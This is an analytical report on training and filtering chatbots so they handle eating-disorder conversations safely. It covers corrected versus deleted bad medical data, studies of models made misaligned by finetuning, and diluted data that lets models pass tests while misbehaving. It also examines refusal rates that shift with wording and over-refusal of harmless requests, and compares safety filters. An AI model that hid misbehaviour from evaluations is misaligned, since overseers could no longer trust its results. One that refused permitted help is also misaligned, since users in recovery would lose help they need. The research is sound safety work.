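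Correction also improved the medical advice. On 200 medical questions that Epifano had kept out of the training data, models trained with a quarter of the answers corrected scored 17.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than models trained on the original data. They scored 12.9 points higher than models trained after deletion, which removes some bad answers without replacing them.

The main judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, still rated 14 of the 1,712 corrections as mostly bad advice, and 7.9% failed a stricter check. A clinic would want a professional to review at least a sample. The finetuning method changed only a very small part of the model, so training all of its weights could give different results.

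### Repairing a trained model, and the exams that missed the damage

Sometimes a developer discovers the bad data only after training. Epifano briefly retrained the models that had a misalignment rate of 28.5%, using 1,712 examples. Training on ordinary chat lowered the rate to 14.9%. Corrections of the original bad answers lowered it to 2.4%, and correct answers to different medical questions lowered it to 2.5%. A developer who can't identify the bad examples could therefore still repair the model with good answers from the same field.

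After repair, the models still scored 10 to 13 points below the 85.5 that the model had scored on the 200 medical questions before any of this finetuning. Epifano did not test whether the repair survives later finetuning. This is a serious gap, because *An Emergent Mirage* found models swinging between good and bad behaviour.

Standard medical exams showed almost none of this. Epifano ran 17 of the finetuned models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and on several similar tests. No model's MedQA score differed from the original model's by more than 0.31 percentage points. Yet when a judge rated the models' written advice, those trained on the untouched data scored between 36 and 40 out of 100, compared with 93 for the original. These models could evidently still pick the right answer from a list while giving bad advice, so a developer who checked only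 exam results would have missed the problem.

### Mixing in ordinary chat

Adding harmless conversations to the training data is easier than correcting the harmful examples, and in one experiment it seemed to be nearly enough to prevent misalignment. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, needed misaligned models to test a tool that describes what is going on inside a model. They finetuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, with ordinary chat making up half of the data. Five of the six models showed negligible misalignment. The exception was Qwen3-8B trained on bad financial advice, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

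Epifano's data was also half ordinary chat, and both the chat and the bad medical advice came from the same sources, but 28.5% of those models' answers were misaligned. The two studies used different models, finetuning methods and test questions, any of which could explain the gap. Karvonen and colleagues used only ten questions, so they may have missed some bad behaviour, though probably not this much. Mixing in chat can help, but a developer can't assume it will work for a particular model.

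Diluting the bad data may also hide the problem. According to Epifano, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on diluted data could pass the usual test questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training examples. For a nutrition chatbot, a question about losing weight might be such a prompt. Epifano did not test for this either, so the corrected models could have the same weakness.

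### Choosing which examples to treat

Correcting thousands of answers takes effort, so it would help to know which ones do the most damage. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) showed that some do much more damage than others. They finetuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about careers, cars or education and estimated how much each example contributed to misalignment. To do this, they compared the direction in which training on the example would push the model's weights with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely.

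The researchers then retrained the model on selected parts of the data, 12 times for each selection. When trained on all of the bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, but removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Training on one chosen 5% of the bad advice led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on another 5% led to them only about 20% of the time.

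The number of harmful examples left after cleaning is therefore a poor measure of the remaining risk. The 200 posts that slipped through the developer's filter could matter very little or a great deal. But even the least influential examples made the model somewhat misaligned, so none were safe to keep. The most damaging examples also differed between models, so a list drawn up for one model may not suit another.

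Estimating influence is expensive and doesn't always work. Epifano tried several such methods. The one that did best in development correlated at 0.87 with the measured effects of removing groups of examples, but at −0.05 on 20 new groups, which is no better than guessing. Asking a language model which answers were most harmful cost a few dollars and worked better. Of the 685 answers it picked, 684 were bad advice, and correcting them lowered misalignment to 22.3%, compared with 25.1% for the 685 that the influence method ranked highest.

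Other attempts to remove selected examples have had mixed results. Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, tried to remove seven unwanted behaviours from OLMo 3 by deleting the finetuning examples that seemed most responsible. For six of the seven, according to Epifano's summary, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in a version of Gemini and traced two of them largely to the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. Such a trait may be spread thinly over thousands of answers that look fine, so deleting the suspicious ones leaves most of its source in place. Having a different model rewrite the answers removed two of the three traits, while removing the same prompts from the training data had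 almost no effect.

Deleting harmful examples can work when they are easier to distinguish from the rest of the data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the research company Goodfire, describes a version of OLMo 2 7B that learned to comply with certain harmful requests during training on preferred and rejected answers. Removing the examples that Goodfire's method flagged and then retraining the model reduced this behaviour significantly. In a community's posts, a harmful attitude may be spread more thinly, because thousands of members share it but few posts state it openly.

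### Filtering before pretraining

A developer who trains a model from scratch can clean the data much earlier. Maini and colleagues did this with small models of 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models on different mixtures. After safety training, all the models looked about equally safe. Differences appeared only after the researchers finetuned the models on harmless school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after this finetuning.

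| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten versions of riskier ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals based on the most harmful pages | 25.1% |
| The same, with educational texts about ethics | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages in the training data made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting harmful pages put their content in a safer context. For example, a language model turned a web page about a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

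As in Epifano's result, deletion did worse than replacement. But each mixture also changed the amount and variety of text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Marking harmful passages with a warning label during pretraining lowered the rate further, to about 8%.

O'Brien and colleagues had much better results with deletion, but they were trying to remove knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them on data from which they had filtered text about dangerous biology. The filtered models knew little about the subject and otherwise performed as well as the unfiltered one. Further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the subject did not fully restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to such training as models protected by earlier methods. They could still use the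 dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

### Whether attitudes can be filtered out like knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues noticed the conflict with Maini's results and tested versions of Maini's filtered models, which did not consistently resist harmful finetuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that a model can't easily acquire precise scientific knowledge if the few documents containing it are missing, but can pick up a tendency such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests from almost anywhere, because it needs no precise knowledge. This explanation fits both sets of results.

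If they are right, filtering would help with only part of the problem of eating disorders. Some harmful answers depend on specific information, such as ways of hiding symptoms, and removing pages that contain it might make a model less able to help. The case for filtering even this information is weaker than in biology, because much of it is ordinary knowledge about food and exercise. Other harmful answers, such as congratulating someone on skipping lunch, require no special knowledge. Admiration for thinness and self-denial is also common in magazines, advertising and fiction, so much of it would remain in the training data after a few forums were removed.

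In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Using medical ability as a test case, they found that this suppressed it as effectively as deleting documents, with less damage to other abilities. Developers of a health chatbot would want to keep its medical knowledge, but they might be able to use the technique on recovery stories, perhaps cutting the few words that give a reader something to copy and keeping the rest. It is harder to see how this would work for an attitude, which may depend on a whole post rather than on particular words.

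None of these studies tested the question on text about self-harm or eating disorders. Mendu and colleagues came closest with a filter that covers pro-anorexia communities, but they left training a model on the filtered data to future work. Maini and colleagues counted phrases about suicide and self-injury in their data but did not report separate safety results for them, and their list of phrases includes nothing about eating disorders. O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology. The bad medical advice in Epifano's study is the closest to harmful health content, but it consists of answers to questions, not posts by people who admire an illness.

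The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with data like that of Chu and colleagues. Researchers could finetune one model on a community's original posts, a second with the harmful posts deleted and a third with them rewritten, then ask all three for posts and for advice. The hard part is deciding what a rewritten post should contain. Epifano's rewriter had a medical question to answer, and such questions usually have better and worse answers, whereas "What would you tweet?" has no correct answer. The rewriter could turn a boast about not eating into something a person in recovery might post, or keep the boast as the user's message and write a kind, sensible reply. The reply seems more useful for a chatbot because it would show the model how to respond to someone like Ellen instead of how to write like her.

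## Training the model to refuse or to answer safely

A developer can write the replies it wants and train the model on them, rather than rely on good replies in forum data. Developers long trained models to refuse dangerous requests outright, but some have since moved towards answers that help as far as is safe. Both approaches use much the same training steps and can fail when a model doesn't notice that someone is at risk.

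### From example answers to a habit of refusing

Refusal training usually begins with finetuning on written examples. The developer collects requests that the model should decline, and people or another language model write a suitable answer to each. If a request asks for help hiding an illness from family, for example, the answer might decline, explain why and suggest someone to talk to. Training makes each word of that answer more probable after such requests, just as it taught Chu and colleagues' models to write like a community. The examples must also include harmless requests with full answers. Otherwise the model could reduce its loss by refusing every request that mentions food.

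Nobody can write an example for every way of asking, so most developers add a second stage. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. The usual formula turns two scores into a prediction about the raters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

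Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Suppose the model writes two answers to Ellen's message about guilt and secret dieting. In answer A it asks about the guilt, and in answer B it gives her a diet plan. If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives about an 82% chance that a rater would choose A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

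The third stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the chatbot may otherwise learn to give strange answers that score well but that no rater would like. Many developers also replace some of the human raters with a model that judges answers against a written policy.

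A lot depends on what the raters see and what the developer tells them. A rater who reads the two replies without Ellen's message may prefer the diet plan because it is practical and friendly. Raters who worry about approving anything dangerous may always choose the more cautious answer, and then the model learns to refuse to help Maya as well.

### What the model has to recognise

In these stages, the model learns which features of a message tended to come before a refusal in training, rather than a rule for deciding who is at risk. If the refused messages mostly named an illness or openly asked for something dangerous, the model will refuse messages with similar wording. Ellen's message does neither, so the model may treat it like an ordinary question about dieting.

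Better training can't enable a model to distinguish between requests with identical wording. Suppose 95 worried parents and five teenagers who want to hide their symptoms all send Savannah Erwin's question about the warning signs of an eating disorder. A model that receives only the text has to either refuse all 100, which leaves the parents without help, or answer all 100, which helps the teenagers hide their symptoms.

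Safety training centred on refusals is also often shallow and brittle, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to make refusals more constructive. One likely reason is that most refusals open with nearly the same few words, so a model can learn the opening more thoroughly than the decision to withhold the advice. This may be how partial refusals arise, although nobody has shown it for eating disorders. Later finetuning on harmless data can weaken even a well-trained refusal.

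### How three models responded to 11,712 prompts

*Food Noise & False Safety*, published by Giulia Pucci and colleagues in June 2026, reports the fullest test of refusals on this subject. Each prompt combined a context the user disclosed with a request. The context was either neutral, giving a general aim such as eating well, or risky, mentioning an eating disorder or making a misleading claim that could make the request look legitimate. Neutral requests asked for a meal suggestion or whether the user could eat some ordinary food, while risky ones asked for a severely restrictive meal plan or for permission to eat something that isn't food.

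The researchers gave all the prompts to three small open-weight models from 2024, without a content filter or a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation). A program with hand-written rules sorted the replies into full refusals, partial refusals and answers with no refusal. It agreed with human labels on 267 of 268 replies, but the researchers had developed the rules on those same replies. The table gives the percentage of full refusals.

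| Model | Both neutral | Risky request only | Risky context only | Both risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.9 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.1 | 1.9 | 94.4 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 15.5 | 46.5 | 96.6 |

No model refused every prompt in which both parts were risky. Newer open-weight models seem to refuse almost no prompts of this kind, so the rates probably don't apply to them.

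Gemma's refusals depended far more on the context than on the request. It refused 94.4% of ordinary requests in a risky context, such as a person with anorexia asking whether they could eat butter, but only 1.9% of risky requests in a neutral context. A model that behaved this way would probably refuse Tom, who says he is recovering from anorexia and needs a careful answer, and give Ellen her diet plan because she never names an illness.

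The figures for risky requests alone look worse than they are. Judging by the prompt templates, ten of every eleven of those requests asked about eating things that aren't food. A model that replies "No, that isn't safe to eat" has answered the question, so the program doesn't count a refusal. This may also explain why Gemma refused less often when both parts were risky than when only the context was. The column therefore provides little evidence about restrictive diets, though most readers would assume that's what it measures.

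Small changes in wording had large effects on refusal rates. Llama refused 82% of prompts that mentioned "anorexia nervosa" but 73% of those that mentioned "anorexia", which is the same illness, and only 41% of those that mentioned binge eating disorder. It refused 67% of prompts that referred to a man and 47% of those that referred to a nonbinary person. These gaps have no clinical justification and are what one would expect from a model that has learned to react to particular words.

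The prompts are also artificial. Only 816 of them (7%) did not mention an eating disorder, whereas most real questions about food presumably do not. An overall refusal rate would therefore be a poor measure of how often a model refuses in everyday use.

### A clinician's view of the answers

One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, rated 268 of the replies as safe or unsafe. The clinician rated all 60 full refusals as safe, along with 93 (44.7%) of the 208 replies that gave some advice. Pucci and colleagues present the 44.7% as a share of all the reviewed replies, but the figures in their table give 57.1% (153 of 268).

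When both parts of the prompt were risky, the clinician rated 15 of Qwen's 22 replies and nine of Llama's 23 unsafe. All 22 of Gemma's replies were safe, including seven that were not refusals. Neutral prompts also produced unsafe advice, in seven of 23 replies from Gemma, seven of 23 from Llama and one of 23 from Qwen. With so few replies in each group, the differences between models are only rough estimates.

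The sample doesn't match the full set very well either. Qwen refused 69.5% of the doubly risky prompts overall but none of the 22 in the sample, which would be very unlikely if the sample were random. This is probably because the sample contained more requests for meal plans. Qwen fully refused 59% of questions about whether the user could eat something but under 4% of requests for meal plans and recommendations. The clinician's percentages are good evidence that these models gave unsafe advice, but they don't show how often that happened across the 11,712 prompts.

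Refusals also had a perfect record largely because of how the clinician rated replies. The clinician rated a reply unsafe if it gave, normalised or reinforced guidance that could sustain disordered eating. A full refusal gives no guidance, so it passes almost by definition. The rating didn't cover whether the reply helped the person who asked.

### Warnings followed by advice

Partial refusals were rare in this test. People found ten among the 268 replies, and the program found them in 0.24% of the full set. In 2023, by contrast, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found a warning in 94% of the harmful text answers it collected.

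The two studies tested different systems and also counted refusals differently. Pucci and colleagues' program recorded no refusal when a model answered directly, even if the answer included cautions or suggested seeing a professional. It counted a reply as a partial refusal only if the reply first declined or qualified the request and then gave concrete advice. Under these rules, many of the answers in the 2023 test would probably have counted as plain compliance.

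The clinician's comments show why the pattern matters even when it is rare. A reply that opens by recommending a specialist sounds careful, but the user can still follow the meal plan below it, and the caution may even make the plan seem more trustworthy. A hurried preference rater could easily reward such a reply for its tone, so the instructions should require raters to look first for advice the user could act on, ignoring the warning as they do.

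### Food noise

A reply can be free of dangerous instructions and still be bad for someone with an eating disorder. "Food noise" means persistent thoughts about food that are unwanted or distressing. In replies to innocent questions, the clinician noticed language that could encourage such thoughts, including moral distinctions between "healthy" and "less healthy" foods and repeated advice about moderation and portion control.

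Pucci and colleagues could not observe users' thoughts in a test like this, so they counted words in the models' replies, using lists that cover common foods, cooking methods, quantities, mealtimes, restriction, ways of feeling full and diet culture. When both parts of the prompt were neutral, about 9% of the words in each model's replies came from these lists. When both were risky, the share fell to 3.0% for Qwen, 1.0% for Gemma and 0.5% for Llama.

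Much of that fall must come from the refusals, which rarely discuss meals. The lists also include words such as "banana", "vegetables", "fresh" and "small", so almost any useful answer to "What should I eat today?" will contain at least one listed word. In the doubly risky condition, about 35% of Gemma's replies contained a diet-culture word, although Gemma fully refused 83% of those prompts. At least half of the replies with such a word must therefore have been refusals, all of which the clinician considered safe. A high count is a reason for a person to read the reply, but penalising these words in training could teach a model to avoid naming food at all, which would make it useless to someone trying to eat normally again.

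### Whether refusing helps the person

A model that refuses gives no advice, so it can't give harmful advice. It also can't rely on what users tell it, because people with eating disorders may conceal their symptoms or misdescribe their situation. Even a friendly answer to a question about butter may do harm. The clinician pointed out that such questions resemble a search for permission and reassurance, which can keep an eating disorder going. Pucci and colleagues conclude that models should refuse as the risk in a prompt rises.

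The specialists consulted also warned that refusal alone is not enough. Pointing people to an official factsheet may do little for an isolated person who wants validation. Some patients experience the illness as part of who they are and avoid ordinary care, and a flat refusal gives them no reason to reconsider. The specialists suggested replies that slow the conversation down, perhaps with a reflective question, and combine empathy with safety. They thought language models that managed this could even be useful in this area.

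Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, describes a similar disagreement over suicide and self-harm. Directing someone in crisis to a hotline seems better than nothing, but they can easily ignore the message.

Users can also draw conclusions from a refusal that the developer never intended. If a person with anorexia asks whether they can eat butter and the chatbot declines to discuss it, they may conclude that butter really is dangerous. Maya, who has shown no sign of illness, may conclude from a refusal that there is something wrong with wanting to lose weight before the summer. These worries are reasonable but rest on judgement. Pucci and colleagues rated replies and did not track what users did after reading them, so their study doesn't show whether a refused user gives up, finds worse advice elsewhere or talks to a doctor.

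On this evidence, a flat refusal is a sensible fallback for a model that would otherwise write a restrictive meal plan. It is a bad default response to everyone who mentions an eating disorder, because some are in recovery and others are asking for the first time. But the specialists' alternative is much harder for a model, which has to distinguish a user who stayed at home because they were sad from one who stayed at home as a punishment for eating. A small model that responds differently to "anorexia" and "anorexia nervosa" is unlikely to do this reliably.

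*ALTSTEER* proposes keeping the model's decision to refuse but steering its activations so that it explains the refusal and offers constructive alternatives. For Tom, the model might decline to write a weight-loss plan but still talk with him about why his clothes no longer fit.

### Rewarding safe answers

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that trains the model to judge whether its answer would be safe, rather than whether the user means harm, as in ordinary refusal training. During finetuning, the model learns to reason through the written safety policy before it replies. In reinforcement learning, the reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. It also credits the model for doing what the user asked or for helping less directly, such as by suggesting a safer route to the same goal.

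A simple reward with these properties multiplies two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A full diet plan for Ellen might score 1 for helpfulness, since it is what she asked for, but only 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. A one-line refusal scores 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is also 0.1. A reply that talks about her guilt, explains why eating regularly matters and suggests someone she could speak to might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward is 0.7, so training pushes the model towards that reply. If training rewarded only the absence of harm, the refusal would have done just as well.

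This approach also helps when the same question could come from a worried parent or a teenager, because the model doesn't have to guess who is asking. It can explain to both how to raise the subject with someone they are worried about and when to see a doctor, while leaving out details that mainly help a person avoid detection. This makes the answer slightly less useful to the parent but gives the teenager little help in hiding the behaviour.

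*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, with its earlier model o3. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. Human and automated graders consistently preferred its answers. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, which favoured the method too. These are better evidence that the training caused the improvement, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

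The method solves only part of the problem for eating disorders. The same diet advice can be safe for Maya and harmful for Ellen, whereas instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever reads them. The reward, like an annotator's label, therefore has to depend on the whole conversation, and the model still has to detect signs of risk.

A safe completion can also look much like a partial refusal, since both may contain a caution and some help. They differ in whether the harmful part is still there. A classifier based on apologetic or cautious phrases will confuse the two.

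### Clinicians as writers and raters

OpenAI has published the most detail on training with clinicians, and most of it concerns self-harm. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped improve GPT-5. Some wrote ideal answers, which can serve as targets for finetuning. Others rated answers from different models or advised on the written guides that define good and bad behaviour. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but not eating disorders.

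Clinicians compared 630 answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, 91% of the new version's answers were acceptable, up from 77% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI also estimates that unsatisfactory answers in real conversations about self-harm fell by 65%.

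The clinicians' ratings are the most useful of these results because the raters were from outside the company, but OpenAI recruited them, chose the conversations and published the figures. The raters came from the same network as the writers of the ideal answers. Members of that network should rate a model trained on their idea of a good answer more highly than other clinicians would.

Even within the network, pairs of experts agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers. If each expert had called half of the answers undesirable, correcting these figures for chance would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, close to the 0.45 that Chu and colleagues' two annotators reached on whether a post was harmful. Training on such ratings can make a model's answers more acceptable on average, but some clinicians will still disagree with them.

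### Newer models, and a large gain on eating disorders

OpenAI reports results for eating disorders in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. The card for *GPT-5.6*, published in August 2026, is the first to include separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI says it trained the model on extra safety data for teenagers and set stricter limits for them on content about eating disorders and body image.

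The table compares these results with OpenAI's earlier ones for self-harm. The second row comes from an addendum to GPT-5's system card, which gives scores for the same two versions of the model. Each figure is the percentage of answers that met OpenAI's policy or its description of good behaviour. OpenAI chose difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

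| Test | Models compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide, difficult conversations | GPT-5, August to October 2025 | 77 | 91 |
| Self-harm, user shows intent | GPT-5, August to October 2025 | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm, difficult prompts | GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Self-harm, simulated long conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 | 90.1 |
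| Self-harm, users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Eating disorders, users under 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.5 | 80.8 |

The eating disorder score rose by 17 points, yet OpenAI says it observed no statistically significant differences on the under-18 tests. A rise of that size would normally be significant if each model were tested on more than about 50 separate conversations, so either the test was very small or the remark about significance doesn't apply to this category. The card doesn't give the number of conversations.

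Eating disorders had the lowest score of the six under-18 categories both before and after the change. OpenAI may have chosen harder conversations for that category. Self-harm training may also have had several years' head start, and self-harm may be easier to recognise than a teenager's unhealthy diet.

The simulated conversations show that safety training can get worse from one model to the next. In that test, a language model plays a troubled, uncooperative user over many turns, and every reply counts toward the score. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's self-harm policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a change OpenAI calls statistically significant. Scores on the test with fixed prompts barely changed, so checking only single replies would have missed the decline. OpenAI reports no matching increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users, and says it is still investigating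 the discrepancy.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories. The eating disorders category had one of the two largest gains. OpenAI had built safety training for teenagers into the main stages of finetuning and reinforcement learning, which it says made the protections more consistent. The scores may not reflect training alone, because OpenAI ran the under-18 tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, and some of these work outside the model.

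The card's main measure, the "safe completion rate", checks only that a reply doesn't break OpenAI's rules. A flat refusal would pass, so a model could raise its rate just by refusing more. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside OpenAI's separate measure of unnecessary refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than the previous models and adds fewer excessive or judgemental warnings. These are the results that bear on Maya.

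### Anthropic's results, and a repair outside the model

Anthropic is also working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which gathers advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts. The company says this advice will inform how it trains and tests its Claude models. Including people with personal experience is sensible because they are best placed to say how a refusal feels to receive.

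In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic lists separate tests for disordered eating and for suicide and self-harm. This addresses Winecoff and Klyman's objection to grouping the two.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, also from June, describes very few refusals of harmless requests. But Anthropic found that the new model had become worse in some respects at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, and said it was working on a training fix for later models.

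Changing a system prompt takes far less time than retraining, so it was a reasonable way to protect people who use the website. But the instructions are not part of the model's weights, so they don't carry over when a nutrition company builds its own chatbot on the same model. Unless the company includes similar instructions in its own system prompt, its users may get the weaker answers.

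## Filtering what users send and what the model returns

A developer can change a content filter without retraining the model, just as they can change a system prompt. The filter can catch some of the harmful answers that remain after refusal training, but these are hard to detect because harmful messages are rare and many of them look much like ordinary ones.

### Where a filter can sit

An input filter checks the user's message before the model replies. This works for an explicit request for help with self-starvation, but the filter has to classify the message before there is an answer to check. If a user writes that they are afraid of relapsing, the filter may flag the message even though the model would have answered it well.

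An output filter checks the model's reply, which takes time. Many chatbots display an answer word by word, but OpenAI's moderation service scores such an answer only once it is complete, according to the company's developer guide. By then the user may have read it, unless the developer holds the text back.

A filter can also receive the earlier messages in a conversation. Llama Guard 4, a filter that Meta publishes for others to run, accepts several turns, but its standard instructions are to assess only the last message, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Companies that finetune models for customers can also filter the training examples those customers upload.

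A filter can score content without blocking it. OpenAI's service can return its scores alongside the model's ordinary answer, and the developer's software then decides what to do. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions, and warns that a sensible refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

### From text to a score

Many filters are language models with a different last step. Instead of predicting the next word, the filter combines its internal numbers into one total, z, for each category of harm. A standard function then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

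score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the filter's weights so that messages annotators labelled harmful get high totals and others get low ones. If Ellen's message about guilt and secret dieting gets a total of −1, its score is 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 would let it through and a threshold of 0.2 would flag it. Llama Guard 4 writes "safe" or "unsafe" instead of giving a score, but a developer can use the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as one.

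A filter score of 0.27 doesn't necessarily mean a 27% chance of harm. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measures the average gap between a filter's confidence and how often it is right. The gap was 13 percentage points for dedicated filters and about 20 for general-purpose models doing the same job. Developers should therefore choose a threshold by testing it on labelled messages, and retest it whenever the provider updates the filter.

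A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. Some filters offer this choice as a setting. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as harmful in strict mode and harmless in loose mode. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found that the larger version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests in strict mode and would have caught 82.3% in loose mode. Strict mode flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but the researchers had deliberately left out borderline requests, which a strict setting is most likely to block by mistake.

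Another filter, Aegis-Guard, comes in two versions. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the "defensive" version treats borderline content as unsafe, while the "permissive" version treats it as safe. A children's service might choose the defensive version, and a forum for people in recovery might choose the permissive one.

### How three filters define the harm

OpenAI's moderation service has three relevant categories. "Self-harm" covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, "self-harm/intent" covers statements by people that they are harming themselves or plan to, and "self-harm/instructions" covers advice on how to do it. Each definition gives eating disorders as an example, along with suicide and cutting, so a developer can't tell from a flag whether the person needs a suicide helpline or an eating disorder service. The word "depicts" is also broad enough to include many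 recovery stories.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the company's own accuracy figures for the three self-harm categories. Each figure summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect filter would score 1. The service scored 0.84 for self-harm, 0.83 for intent and only 0.67 for instructions, the category that would have to catch a dangerous diet plan.

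Llama Guard 4 includes disordered eating in its self-harm category, which covers content that enables, encourages or excuses "intentional self-harm". That wording fits eating disorders badly, because people who have one may not see it as self-harm. A separate category, "Specialized Advice", covers medical, legal and financial advice. Developers can rewrite or remove any of these categories.

A third kind of filter checks text against a policy written in ordinary language instead of a fixed set of categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, works this way. A developer could give it the definition of harm that annotators use, including the signs of risk that would make a diet plan unsafe for Ellen. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subjects that are difficult for smaller classifiers, when developers have few labelled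 examples and speed matters less. Eating disorders fit the first two conditions well.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was right on 46.3% of the company's internal test items. This is lower than its accuracy on individual policies, because each item came with several policies and the model had to apply all of them correctly. If an item had eight policies and the model got each one right 90% of the time, independently, it would pass only 43% of such items. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

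A clear written definition doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. When *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested general-purpose models with written definitions, GPT-5.2 caught only 35% of graphic violence, a category with fairly obvious signs. A developer would need to test a policy on eating disorders separately.

### How much the filters catch

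Waibl and colleagues compared 24 filters on harmful requests and 23 on harmful answers. Their self-harm category, which covers suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, had 100 requests and 100 answers. The table gives the percentage of these that each of five filters caught, and the percentage of 300 harmless requests that each wrongly flagged. GPT-5.2 is a general-purpose model that the researchers asked whether a text was harmful.

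| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 87.4 | 84.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.2 | 89.0 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86.5 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 91.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.6 | 95.2 | 0.3 |

With so few items, each recall figure could easily be several points too high or too low, but the gap in recall between requests and answers is too large to ignore for Llama Guard 4 and GPT-5.2. The gap may arise because a request about self-harm often sounds like a plea for help, while a harmful answer contains the dangerous advice itself. A developer who used either model only on users' messages would miss about a third of the harmful requests in this test.

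Waibl and colleagues report one figure for the whole category, so the table above doesn't show how many eating disorder messages the filters caught. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) give separate figures in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. They had language models write 900 messages as if from people in various kinds of crisis and 900 ordinary health messages, which two clinicians then labelled. They compared OpenAI's service and an NVIDIA filter with one built by Verily, a health technology company. The table below gives the percentage of messages flagged.

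| Filter | Eating disorder | Self-harm | Suicide | Ordinary health messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 27.2 | 70.2 | 67.5 | 0.1 |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 58.4 | 84.0 | 76.2 | 24.4 |
| Verily | 88.0 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's service flagged only 34 of the 125 messages about eating disorders, although its definitions mention these disorders. Subtle wording probably isn't the main reason, since about 91% of all the crisis messages expressed the risk directly. A filter with a good overall score for self-harm could therefore still miss most messages about eating disorders.

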